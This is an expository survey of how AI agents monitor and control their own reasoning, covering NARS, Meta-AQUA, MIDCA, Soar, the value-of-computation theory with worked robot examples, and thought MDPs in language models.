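Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and information about the modules' dependencies to infer that one of the three caused the trouble, and it sends a report to a developer. The example is useful because the first sensor reading, faulty output in three modules, overstates the number of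 faulty modules.

One response to this problem is to separate collecting data from interpreting it. Huebscher and McCann describe Kinesthetics eXtreme, a system in which "probes" extract data from a program and "gauges" filter and combine the data. By comparing the times of different events, the gauges can trace a series of failures back to the one that started it.

Monitoring also takes processing power and bandwidth. Huebscher and McCann mention QMON, a monitor that reduces this overhead by varying how often it takes readings and how much data it collects. They also cite work in which a small subset of available performance measurements provided 90% of the accuracy in classifying applications.

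Delay causes a different kind of error. Huebscher and McCann warn that the servers may no longer be overloaded by the time a manager has updated its model and made a plan. Actuators can be slow too. Suppose a new server takes five minutes to start, and the manager checks response times every minute. If it acts on response times alone, it will order extra servers five times before the first one is ready. To avoid this, the manager needs to record the orders it has already given.

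### Operations on reasoning in NARS

The managed element in these examples is hardware or software that does a job for a user. In NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System developed by Pei Wang, the managed element is the system's own reasoning. NARS draws conclusions from experience, assuming that its knowledge, time and memory are always insufficient. In each cycle it selects a concept, a task and a belief, usually ones with high priority, and combines the task and the belief to derive new tasks. It then adjusts their priorities.

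Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, call the internal actuators of this process "mental operations". One operation lets the system doubt a belief. NARS stores two numbers with each belief, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w,  c = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in favour. The 1 in the second formula is the default value of an adjustable constant.

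Suppose NARS controlled the vacuum robot and had found the kitchen dirty on all nine evenings it checked. Its belief that the kitchen is dirty in the evening would have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. More evidence can raise or lower a belief's frequency, but it can only raise the confidence. If the robot then learned that its dust sensor had been unreliable all along, it could use the doubting operation to lower the confidence. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would leave the belief with the weight of a single observation.

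Another operation directs attention to a concept when no new task requires it. A third creates a task of a new type; for example, the judgment that it is cold can lead to the goal of closing the window. Wang explains in *Self-awareness and self-control* that operations on beliefs and priorities use relative indicators such as "high" and "low" rather than the underlying numbers, so the reasoning process can influence these quantities but cannot set them exactly.

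NARS also has sensors for its reasoning. In each cycle, it records which concept it selected and which task led to which other task. It can later use this record to answer questions such as where a conclusion came from. Wang and colleagues treat the record as internal experience, which enters the system through input channels much as a camera image or a battery reading does.

In Wang and colleagues' account of feelings, such a channel lets NARS reason about its own satisfaction. NARS continually calculates how far events match its desires, and this measure of satisfaction affects how it allocates resources. But it can't use the number as a premise in its reasoning until a "feel" operation turns it into a statement. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues told the system that it was close to a wolf and that running away from a close wolf would keep it from getting hurt. The system ran, and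 they told it that it had not been hurt. The feel operation then reported that the system was relatively satisfied, with a frequency of 0.65. When they asked how it could be satisfied, it answered that running away from a nearby wolf would do it, with a confidence of 0.40.

This shows that a reasoning system can learn from a report on its own condition, but the example is scripted and isn't compared with a system that lacks the operation. Self-knowledge in NARS is also limited by design. The system detects only some of its internal events and lacks the resources to follow up all of those. Its mental operations are simple enough to finish in constant time, and they can't change its grammar, its rules of inference or the basic routines that manage its memory.

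### What an agent can sense and change in itself

The things an agent can sense or change in itself range from its battery to its goals, and they differ in how readings go wrong and how soon a change takes effect.

| Target | Sensing it | Changing it | Likely error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Reading a battery gauge or processor temperature | Throttling the processor | The gauge drifts as the battery ages | The processor slows at once but takes longer to cool |
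| Component health | Running tests on a new software module | Returning to the old version | The tests miss a fault or implicate the wrong module | Minutes in the accounting example, longer for rare faults |
| Reasoning traces | Looking up which task led to a conclusion | Giving a concept more attention | The record leaves out steps | The record is available after each cycle, but the change affects only later ones |
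| Memory | Retrieving a stored map or belief | Deleting the map or doubting the belief | The entry is intact but out of date | Retrieval is fast, but an error may go unnoticed until the robot uses the map |
| Parameters | Reading a web server's configuration | Altering a setting | The file and the running program have different values | The server may have to restart and handle many requests before the effect is clear |
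| Goals | Reading a stored goal or utility function | Changing the goal's priority | The stored goal leaves out something the user wants | The system can adopt the goal at once, but the omission may appear only in its later behaviour |

Sensing tends to be physical at the top of the table and closer to an ordinary memory lookup at the bottom. A battery gauge is obviously a sensor, but a program reading its own goals is less obviously sensing anything.

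### When is reading a variable a form of sensing?

Programs read stored values all the time, so if every read counted as sensing, every program would count as monitoring itself. Similarly, nearly all the control in NARS comes from the system itself, but Wang and colleagues say that calling all of it self-control "would trivialize the notion".

Calling a read a sensor is informative if the reading can be wrong, obtaining it takes resources such as time or power, and a decision depends on it. The vacuum robot's battery gauge qualifies because it can stick, reading it uses time and power, and a low reading sends the robot back to its charger. An engineer who treats the gauge as a sensor knows to ask how accurate it is, how often to read it and what the robot will do if it fails.

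A contrasting case is a counter that makes the robot stop after ten suck commands. A decision depends on the counter, but reading it uses almost no resources, and the stored value is the count that the program uses. Calling it a "command sensor" would only rename it. But whether a reading can be wrong depends on what it is supposed to measure. If the program treats the same number as a measure of how many squares are clean, the number can be wrong, because the suction motor may have failed after the sixth command.

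The same applies to goals. A program that looks up its goal can retrieve the stored text perfectly, and simply reading that text is hardly worth calling sensing. But the lookup may be badly wrong if the program uses it to measure what the user wants. Kephart and Chess warn that self-managing systems will magnify the consequences of any mistake people make in specifying goals.

The cost condition matters because an agent with a free and instant test would have no reason to skip it. Suppose the robot loses one point each time it tests its dust sensor and 500 points if a fault goes undetected. If one sensor in a thousand is stuck and the test always finds the fault in time, a test saves 0.5 points on average, which is less than the point it uses, so it isn't worth running. In the earlier example, the probability of a stuck sensor rose to about 6% after 20 return visits with only Clean readings.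 A test would then save about 30 points on average and would be worth running.

Log files often fail the third condition. A log can contain errors and take up a lot of disk space, but it isn't a sensor for the program that writes it if the program never uses it. Kephart and Chess expected early autonomic systems to do little more than gather information for human administrators. A log used this way is a sensor for the administrator, or for a larger system that includes the administrator. The ratings in the cloud example would become a sensor for the application once a poor rating could change its choice of provider.

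All three conditions come in degrees. A hardware fault can corrupt any stored value, including the counter, and every read uses some resources. A sensor can also meet all three without being internal, as a camera pointed at the floor does.

Similar conditions apply to actuators. Assigning a new value to a variable is hardly an action on oneself if the assignment can't fail and has no further effect. Throttling a processor is different because it may fail to cool the chip and it slows the robot's planner. Wang and colleagues add a stricter requirement, reserving "self-control" for actions that the system chooses by deliberating about the case at hand and attributing its fixed routines to the designer. If the chip's own circuitry slows it down above a certain temperature, regardless of the program's commands, that circuitry is a safety mechanism for the robot rather than an internal actuator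 for its program.

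## Does self-monitoring need a separate level above reasoning?

If an agent can sense its own reasoning, some process has to interpret the readings and decide what to change. Designers disagree about which process should do this. In a layered design, a second reasoner monitors the first and corrects it. In a unified design, a single reasoner handles facts about its own work the same way it handles facts about the world.

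Both camps use the same two terms. The object level is reasoning about the world, such as planning a route across a flat. The meta-level monitors and controls object-level reasoning, such as by noticing that the planner has produced the same blocked route three times.

### Monitoring and control in human memory

The layered design has its roots in psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, studied how people judge and manage their own memories. They define the two levels by the direction of information flow. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates the meta-level's model of it. In control, information flows down to start, continue or stop an activity at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings back no information, so the meta-level also needs monitoring to detect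 the effects of its control.

The relation between the meta-level and the object level is one-way, because only the meta-level has a model of the other. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments are not meta-levels for each other, because the information goes both ways.

Nelson and Narens's main example is a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well each item must be learned, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and then either keeps studying or moves on. The student therefore stops when they judge that they have reached the target, even if they haven't. In one experiment they describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled only 49% of the items.

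A possible reason is that people can monitor long-term memory only by copying its contents into working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking about. Someone who has just studied an item may be judging the copy still in working memory. Preliminary results suggested that people judged their memory better after a short delay. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a similar error, in which people in a hurry take the ease of their thinking as a sign that the answer is right.

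Nelson and Narens conclude that researchers should treat introspection as an imperfect instrument and study its distortions. Distorted introspection still matters because people act on it.

### A second loop around the first

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, apply this scheme to AI by adding a second loop above the one between agent and environment. They call the world in which the agent acts the ground level. The object level perceives the ground level and selects actions, while the meta-level monitors the object level and controls how it reasons. The object level is therefore the meta-level's environment, just as the route planner was the environment for the vacuum robot's supervising routine.

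The simplest case is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it if given more time. The meta-level decides whether to carry out the plan or let the planner continue. It can do this without perceiving the ground level if it has a rough estimate of how much an extra second of planning usually improves the plan and how much harm the delay does.

Cox and Raja warn that supervising an agent's reasoning from a higher level can interfere with how well it acts. A robot that spends processor time supervising its planner may not reach a door before it closes. They therefore think it is important to identify which decisions need supervision.

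### One failure in Meta-AQUA

Deciding when to stop a planner takes very little knowledge of how the planner works, but working out why a piece of reasoning went wrong takes much more. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, built a program called Meta-AQUA to do this. It reads simple computer-generated stories and explains why the characters act as they do. In one story, police visit a house where a lodger called Elvis has hidden marijuana in a vase, and the program handles the visit as follows:

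1. The police dog barks at the vase. Meta-AQUA's definition of barking allows only animate targets, so it flags an anomaly and generates the question of why the dog barked.
2. It retrieves the one explanation it has, that dogs bark when threatened, and supposes that the vase threatened the dog. It finds nothing to confirm this and suspends the question.
3. The story later states that the dog barks if it detects the marijuana. This contradicts the stored explanation, so Meta-AQUA stops reading and passes a trace of its reasoning to its learning component. The trace records the question, the decisions that followed and the basis for each.
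4. The learning component searches a library of common reasoning failures and finds a pattern that fits: a new kind of situation prompted an old explanation, which later evidence refuted. Matching the pattern to the trace picks out three faults. The definition of barking is too narrow, the correct explanation is missing, and the memory index brought up the threat explanation in the wrong circumstances.
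5. These faults produce two learning goals. One is to reconcile the definition of barking with a dog that barks at a vase. The other is to separate the two explanations so that the program retrieves each in the right setting, which first requires a general version of the new one.
6. A planner arranges the available learning methods into a sequence. Meta-AQUA widens the definition, generalises the new explanation, files it in memory, and then adjusts the indexes of both explanations together.

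In the last step, Meta-AQUA had to replace the definition before it filed the explanations, because the indexes depend on the definition.

In a later story a dog barked at a refrigerator, and Meta-AQUA detected no anomaly and predicted that the police would find contraband. But when a dog barked at a rug, the program could not explain why, because it had filed the new explanation under containers and a rug is not one. It set out to learn the explanation again, and found the existing one only when it stored the result. It merged the two into a rule about dogs barking at hiding places. Its first diagnosis, that it lacked the knowledge, was wrong. A trace records that a retrieval failed, but not whether the missing item exists elsewhere in memory.

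Cox and Ram tested three versions on six runs totalling 166 stories. For each odd or interesting event, a version scored one point for posing a question, one for giving any answer, and one if the researcher judged the answer correct.

| Version | Mean score per run |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis, learning goals and a planned sequence of methods | 93.7 |
| Diagnosis, then learning methods in random order | 76.0 |
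| No learning | 46.7 |

The gap between the two learning versions varied widely, from 85 against 81 in one run to 103 against 66 in another. In the run that Cox and Ram report in most detail, the full version gave 25 correct answers with 8 attempts to learn, while the random-order version gave 7 with 26 attempts. On one story in that run, random ordering did worse than no learning, because one learning method can interfere with another.

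This is good evidence that planning what to learn helps, but weaker evidence that self-monitoring itself does, because both learning versions had the trace and the diagnosis. Measuring what those contribute would require a version that learned without them.

Meta-AQUA's two levels also overlap, because it explains its own failures with the same basic algorithm that it uses to explain the story. Cox (2005) extended this overlap in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* by putting Meta-AQUA inside an agent that acts in a small game world. When a creature called the Wumpus screams unexpectedly, the agent explains the scream by hunger and adopts the goal of feeding it. It could instead have concluded that its knowledge of screaming was faulty. Any agent with internal actuators faces this choice between changing the world and changing itself. Cox left the decision process for future work and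 hard-coded the agent to change the world.

### A layered architecture built for the purpose

Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, found two large gaps in Meta-AQUA: it has no memory of its own past experiences and no explicit model of itself, so it could not answer questions about which tasks it does well. They criticized the metacognitive loop, a module that monitors another system for unexpected results, for the same gaps. Their remedy was to design an architecture around metacognition from the start.

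Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, describe a working version called MIDCA. Its object level goes through six phases: perceiving, interpreting, evaluating goals, choosing a goal, planning and acting. After each phase, MIDCA runs an entire metacognitive cycle, which compares the trace with expectations of the form

(sᵢ, αᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

Here sᵢ is the agent's mental state before a process, αᵢ is the process, and sᵢ₊₁ is the mental state that should follow. A mental state is a list of seven items, including the current goal, the current plan and the explanations generated so far. For example, if the agent has a goal before planning, it should have a plan afterwards.

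Suppose a gardening agent sprays an invasive plant with herbicide and kills the native plant beside it. The death violates an expectation about the garden, and the object level should explain it. If the object level doesn't, because the agent doesn't know that herbicide can drift to neighbouring plants, an expectation about the agent's reasoning has also failed. This second failure triggers the meta-level, which can set a goal to learn the missing fact. An agent that monitored only the garden would detect the dead plant but wouldn't detect that it had failed to explain the death.

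### The same machinery for both

Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* that self-monitoring doesn't require a separate set of modules. The Common Model is a consensus outline of a human-like mind, drawn from several cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose programs meant to reproduce the fixed structure of a mind. In the model, working memory holds the agent's current situation and goals. Procedural memory stores knowledge about what to do in different situations. On every cycle, it tests the contents of working memory and selects one action, which may change working memory directly, request a fact from long-term memory or move a limb.

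On their account, reasoning becomes metareasoning when working memory contains information about the agent's own thinking and the reasoning uses it. They propose three additions to supply that information:

- Each module gets a process-state buffer, an area of working memory that reports how the module is doing. It might show that a retrieval failed, that confidence in a result is low, or that an answer seems to exist but hasn't arrived.
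- Episodic memory automatically records the contents of working memory over time, so the agent can later reconstruct a stretch of its own reasoning.
- Working memory can hold hypothetical states, past or future, alongside the present one. They must be similar enough to the real state for the agent's ordinary knowledge to apply, but they carry a mark so that the agent doesn't mistake them for reality.

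Existing architectures have parts of this. The clearest case is Soar, in which rules propose possible actions, called operators, and a fixed decision procedure picks one using stored preferences. Soar reaches an impasse if no rule proposes a new operator, if the preferences don't settle which of several operators to choose, or if it has chosen an operator but lacks the knowledge to apply it. It then creates a substate, a fresh workspace for dealing with the problem. If the impasse is a tie, Soar records the tie and the tied operators in the substate, so the agent can reason about its failure to decide.

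Laird and colleagues illustrate this with a chess player whose memorised opening moves have run out. Several moves are available, and the player has no reason to prefer any of them. In the substate, the agent tries each move on an internal copy of the position, compares the results and chooses one, which ends the impasse. Learning can then make the choice routine, so a similar position need not cause an impasse again. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) calls this learning "chunking".

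One could object that comparing chess positions is reasoning about chess, and that only the trigger, the failure to choose, concerns the agent. If every search that follows a tie counts as metareasoning, so does much ordinary planning.

Their Wordle example is more plainly about the self. An agent looking for a five-letter word retrieves "tripe", and the buffer for its factual memory marks the word as uncommon. The agent then searches its episodic memory for an occasion when "tripe" was a Wordle answer. It finds none, but the buffer for that search marks the word as very familiar. The agent reasons that an uncommon word could be this familiar only if it had been an answer before, so it discards the word. Both buffers work as internal sensors in the sense of the previous section, because their readings can mislead, the extra retrieval takes time, and the decision depends on the result. The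 inference could also fail if the word were familiar for another reason, such as the agent having recently read a lot of recipes.

In the refrigerator example, a one-armed robot puts away leftovers by opening and closing the door for each item. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the episode and finds that it kept returning to the same situation, with the door closed and food still on the counter. It then imagines having just stored an item with others left to store, suppresses the action of closing the door, and learns to leave the door open in that situation. For five items, this would cut the number of door movements from ten to two.

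Much like Meta-AQUA, the robot examines a trace, finds a fault and changes its own knowledge. But it does so in the workspace it uses for handling leftovers, with the same kind of rules. However, both examples are worked illustrations rather than experiments, and the robot began its review only because somebody complained.

### What each design costs

| | Layered design | Unified design |
|---|---|---|
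| Access to long-term memory | The meta-level may inspect the stored knowledge that drives reasoning | The agent can examine only what it has brought into working memory |
| Speed | Monitoring can run in parallel, or take turns with reasoning as in MIDCA | Monitoring takes cycles that the task could have used |
| Interference with the task | Commands from the meta-level may disrupt reasoning that was going well | Imagined states may be confused with real ones, and an urgent task may crowd out monitoring |
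| What must be built | A trace, a model of the reasoner, and machinery for diagnosis and control | Buffers, episodic memory and marked hypothetical states, plus knowledge of how to use them |

The memory restriction can delay the discovery of errors in stored rules. Suppose the vacuum robot has a rule that its charger is in the kitchen, but someone has moved it to the hall. A meta-level with access to the rules could check them all after the move. A unified agent would probably find the error only when it retrieved the rule or reached the kitchen and found no charger. Laird and colleagues accept this loss in return for efficient processing and a better match with models of human memory. Nelson and Narens's own account supports them here, since people also have to copy an item into working memory before they can judge it.

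Laird and colleagues describe layered designs as running reasoning and metareasoning in parallel, but not all layered designs do. MIDCA runs a metacognitive cycle after each phase of reasoning, so if each cycle took half as long as the phase before it, the whole loop would take 50% longer. Cox and colleagues concede that because of its overhead and complexity, metacognition "is not a panacea". A unified agent takes extra time only when it examines its own reasoning, but it may not do so when it is busiest, which could be when its reasoning most needs checking.

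The unified design needs fewer new parts, but it relies on knowledge to do much of what those parts would do. Laird and colleagues say they do not specify the extensive knowledge people use to think about their own thinking. Meta-AQUA's library of failure patterns is a small sample of that knowledge, and designers would have to give a unified agent something similar or find a way for the agent to learn it.

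The examples suggest that self-monitoring needs a record of the reasoning and a way to use it, but not a second reasoner. The case for a separate monitor is stronger when a fault could disable the reasoner itself. If the cycle that selects Soar's operators froze, Soar could not use a substate to report the fault, but an independent timer could restart the program. The timer can be simple, because restarting the program does not require understanding the reasoning.

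### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor can also be wrong, as Meta-AQUA was about the rug. If reasoning needs a monitor because it makes mistakes, the monitor seems to need one too, and so on without end. Nelson and Narens allow for more than two levels, though they did not need them in their own work.

A monitor can be useful even if nothing has checked it, contrary to what the objection assumes. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in ten is still worth having, and the students in the memory experiment would hardly have done better with no sense of what they had learned. But some monitoring errors will do harm, so a designer still has to decide where to stop checking.

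The usual way to end the regress is to keep the top level fixed. Meta-AQUA can revise its knowledge of dogs, but its designers wrote the procedure that diagnoses failures. The last step of its algorithm, evaluating whether the learning worked, is marked "not implemented". Errors in a fixed top level persist until a person finds them. If a pattern in Meta-AQUA's library recommended the wrong learning goal, the program would keep adopting that goal whenever the pattern seemed to fit.

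Another answer is to let one level apply to itself. In Soar, reasoning inside a substate can reach an impasse, which creates a further substate. The architecture adds levels as problems arise, so designers don't have to build a third or fourth. This removes the need for infinitely many monitors, but the process may never finish, since each substate may lead to another. The review can also repeat errors in the reasoning it checks. An agent that wrongly believes its memory is reliable will probably use the same belief when it reviews its own reasoning.

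Monitors can also check each other. In *Metareasoning*, the introduction to a book they edited, Cox and Raja describe a design by Kennedy in which several meta-levels watch and protect one another, with none at the top. With two monitors, A checks B and B checks A, so neither needs a third to check it. This works best if the monitors fail for different reasons, since two copies of the same program would tend to miss the same faults.

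The remaining answer is to stop when further monitoring would lose more than it saves, as with the test of the dust sensor. Suppose that faulty reasoning loses a robot 5 points per run on average, and that a monitor uses 1 point per run and prevents 90% of that loss. The first monitor is worth running because it saves 4.5 points. A second monitor that also used 1 point and caught 90% of what the first one missed would save only another 0.45 points, so it would not be worth running.

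A designer can do this calculation in advance. An agent that does it while running has to spend time on it, and if the agent first had to work out whether the calculation was worth doing, the regress would start again. At some point it needs a rule that it applies without deliberating. Cox and Ram tentatively suggest two. One is to introspect only if the available learning methods could interfere with each other. The other is to skip introspection if a failure has more than a certain number of symptoms, because the diagnosis might then take too long. Both rules are quick to apply because neither estimates what introspection would gain in a given case, so each will sometimes skip a diagnosis that would have been worth the time.

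## How can an agent decide whether to keep thinking or to act?

Cox and Raja call deciding when to stop reasoning and act the most basic decision in classical metareasoning. Deciding when to stop checking one's reasoning is a special case of this. Their planner is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it always has a plan ready and can keep improving it.

Suppose the vacuum robot needs to reach its charger. After one second, its planner has found a route that takes 60 seconds to drive. After two seconds it has one that takes 50, after three 45, and after four 44.5. The robot should set off after three seconds, because the fourth second of planning saves only half a second of driving. But the robot doesn't know these times in advance. Before each second of planning, it has to estimate how much driving time the next route is likely to save.

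### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald developed a general way to make this estimate in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) and their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treat each computation as an action that takes time and changes the agent's beliefs about which action to take in the world. The agent can then weigh the computation's benefit against the time it takes. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision.

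The value of a computation C is the expected value of the best choice after it, minus the value of the best choice now, minus its cost:

VOC(C) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − cost(C)

Here μᵢ is the agent's current estimate of the value of option i, and μᵢ′ is its estimate after the computation. The agent doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages over the possible results. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the 1991 book, lists two cases in which an agent should not compute: when the time taken outweighs the gain, and when the result cannot make a difference. A computation therefore has no value to the agent if every possible result would lead to the same choice, even if the agent would learn a lot from it.

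Suppose the robot's battery is nearly flat and there are two routes to the charger. Route A, through the hall, succeeds 60% of the time. Route B, through the kitchen, is new, and the robot considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its planner can simulate trips along B, and the simulated trips succeed as often as real ones would. After s successes in n simulated trips, the robot's estimate of B's success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulated trips, the estimate is 0.5, which is below A's 0.6, so the robot would take A if it had to choose then.

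One trial will succeed or fail with equal probability. A success raises the estimate for B to 0.667, and the robot switches to B. A failure lowers it to 0.333, and the robot stays with A. The expected value of the best choice after the trial is

½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633

Running the simulated trial raises the robot's chance of reaching the charger by 0.033, before counting the resources the trial uses. The robot should run it if using those resources lowers the same chance by less than 0.033. If the trial uses enough power to lower the chance by 0.01, the net gain is 0.023.

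The robot can then repeat the calculation. After a success, a second trial is again worth 0.033, because a failure would send the robot back to A. After a failure, a second trial on its own is worth nothing, because even a success would only bring B back to 0.5.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Now suppose route A succeeds 70% of the time. One successful trial of B would raise B's estimated success rate only to 66.7%, so the robot will take A whatever the trial shows. The trial therefore has no value, and under the formula the robot should not run it, however little effort it takes.

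But the robot could plan to run one trial, and a second only if the first succeeds:

| Result | Probability | Trials run | Final choice | Gain over taking A now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 1 | A | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/6 | 2 | A | 0 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 2 | B, now at 0.75 | 0.05 |

The expected gain is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the plan uses 1.5 trials on average, so it is worthwhile if each trial subtracts less than about 0.011 from the gain. Being able to stop after a failure raises this limit. If the robot had to run both trials, the limit would be 0.0083.

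The mistake is to value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption and showed that it doesn't hold in general. *Learning to select computations* (2017) instead defines a computation's value as the improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalty for the whole sequence of computations. If the planner from the start of this section would gain nothing from a fourth second of thinking but find a short cut in the fifth, the single-step assumption would make it stop before finding the short cut.

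Looking one step ahead can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald wrote an Othello program that estimated the value of its computations. It soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search, which looks a set number of moves ahead and skips branches that can't affect its choice. Both programs scored positions in the same way, but theirs examined far fewer. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), which dates from 1990, Russell refined the program so that it could evaluate one possible reply at a time. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, the new version won six games to two while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but the sixtyfold difference in positions is unlikely to be due to luck. The count leaves out the work of deciding which positions to examine.

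### The metalevel decision process

To plan several computations ahead, Hay and colleagues wrote the problem as a Markov decision process, the same formalism that reinforcement learning uses for acting in the world. The parts of this metalevel process are as follows:

- A state is what the agent has learned from its computations so far. In the route example it is the number of simulated successes and failures.
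- An action is either a computation or "stop".
- A computation leads to a new state, with probabilities that come from the agent's current beliefs. After s successes and f failures, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).
- Each computation earns a reward of −c, its cost. Stopping earns maxᵢ μᵢ, the estimated value of the best option.

The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is then

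V(s) = E[−cN + maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N)]

where N is the number of computations the policy performs and S_N is the state in which it stops.

If route A is worth 0.7 and each trial subtracts 0.01, one can find the best policy by working backwards from states where more trials can't be worthwhile. The policy is to simulate B up to three times, taking A at the first failure and B after three successes. It is worth about 0.007 more than taking A at once and uses 1.8 trials on average.

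Hay and colleagues proved several results about such processes. The best policy always stops eventually, and the average number of computations it performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The robot would gain 0.045 on average from learning B's exact success rate, so at this value of c the best policy runs at most 4.5 trials on average. For problems with one known and one unknown option, they also proved that the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials in any single run, where λ is the value of the known option. For the robot, this limit is 18. The best policy uses far fewer trials than either limit allows, but both limits are quick to calculate, and the second means that a computer can solve the process exactly in time proportional to 1/c².

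They also showed that an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever it chooses to compute, the best policy would compute too.

A perfectly rational agent may lose more utility by deliberating than it could gain from a better decision. Suppose that A succeeds half the time, that B's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and that each simulated trial of B lowers the agent's utility by 0.005. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the numbers are equal, the probability that they will be equal again after two more trials is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The agent then knows no more about B's rate than it did at the start, and since it can't recover the utility it has lost, it has the same reason to continue as before. In about one run in 650, it will lose more than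 the 0.083 that it would have gained from knowing B's rate at the outset.

The best computation can also depend on the value of an option it doesn't evaluate. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. If there is a third option with a known value of 0, the agent should investigate the first option before the second. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, because it can take the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. No method that scores each option without considering the others can get both cases right.

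### Keeping the cost of metareasoning down

Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes time. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

One remedy is to skip estimating the value of further thinking when a simple test shows that it is zero. Russell's Othello program skips a position if no change in its value could alter the choice of move. The program also looks up the probability distributions it needs in precomputed tables, and approximates a formula that would otherwise require impractically large tables.

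Another approach is to solve an easier problem. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy considers any number of future computations, but only about one option at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of options. In tests with 25 options of unknown value, its total loss from poor choices and time spent computing was lower than that of every other policy they tried. The one-step policy did badly because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

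Hay and colleagues used a rougher method for the board game Go, where a program has no reliable prior beliefs about the moves. The program calculated an upper limit on the value of further simulations and moved once that limit fell below a set threshold, saving its unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, it won 64% of its games against a version of the same program that used a standard rule called UCT. They argue that UCT avoids options that look bad because it is designed for a different problem, in which every trial is a real action with real losses. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a program can check whether the move is really as bad as it looks.

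Russell and Subramanian move the decision from the agent to its designer. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. The designer can spend a week working out how long the robot should think, and the robot then follows the answer. In the route example, the answer is one instruction about three simulations. This approach depends on the designer anticipating the conditions the robot will meet. If simulations later become slower, or the kitchen route improves, the stored instruction may be wrong and the robot cannot notice.

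### Thinking as an action in a language model

Reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, also perform computations that affect only themselves. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why training by reward alone produces this behaviour, even though the intermediate steps earn no reward and don't change the outside world.

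A thought Markov decision process, or "thought MDP", has the usual environment states, actions and rewards, plus a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change thought states. At each step the agent takes either an environment action or a thought action. A thought action changes the thought state, but it earns no reward and doesn't change the environment. In a language model, the thought actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that don't count when the response is graded, and the thought state is the text of those tokens so far.

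Hanna and Corrado proved that the best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks. With a discount factor of γ, thinking for k steps before taking a good action multiplies the action's value by γᵏ, so a policy that took the action immediately would do better.

This seems to contradict Hay and colleagues, whose best policies often compute, but the two frameworks differ in what the agent can know without computing. In the metalevel process, the robot can learn about route B only by simulating it. A policy in a thought MDP may already assign the right action to every situation, as if a language model had memorised the answer to every possible sum. Thinking is useful to agents whose policies fall short of that, including every real language model.

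During training, the agent's policy is still imperfect, and its behaviour may be better in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado showed that a policy improvement step will choose a thought action only if it leads to a thought state with a higher value. The increase must also make up for the delay. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the best immediate action has a value of 0.5. Thinking is worthwhile if it leads to a state with a value of 0.6, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but not if that state's value is 0.55, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The discount discourages unproductive thinking, as the cost c does in the metalevel process.

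The theory therefore requires that a model already perform better after some thoughts than without them. Hanna and Corrado tested this on 11 openly available models by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. One prompt contained only the problem, and the model could write out its own working. The other also included the working, with the running totals filled in. Accuracy rose for every model with the second prompt, from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 28.5% for the weakest, Tulu-2-7b. This shows that the right thoughts help, but because the experimenters supplied the working and left only one addition to do, it doesn't show that these models would produce such thoughts unaided.

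Their second experiment let an agent choose its own thoughts. They trained a small network to imitate an agent wandering between two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid. The wanderer sometimes output "A" before heading for the lower right corner or "B" before heading for the upper left. They then rewarded the network for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. A network that could still output the letters learned much faster than one that couldn't. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without letters. A trained agent output "A", went to the first corner, output "B" and went to the second. The letters didn't affect the grid, so they worked as internal actuators that switched on skills the network already had.

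The environment in a thought MDP does not change while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado note that this assumption suits text and board games better than driving. It also would not suit a vacuum robot in a flat where people may shut doors while it thinks.

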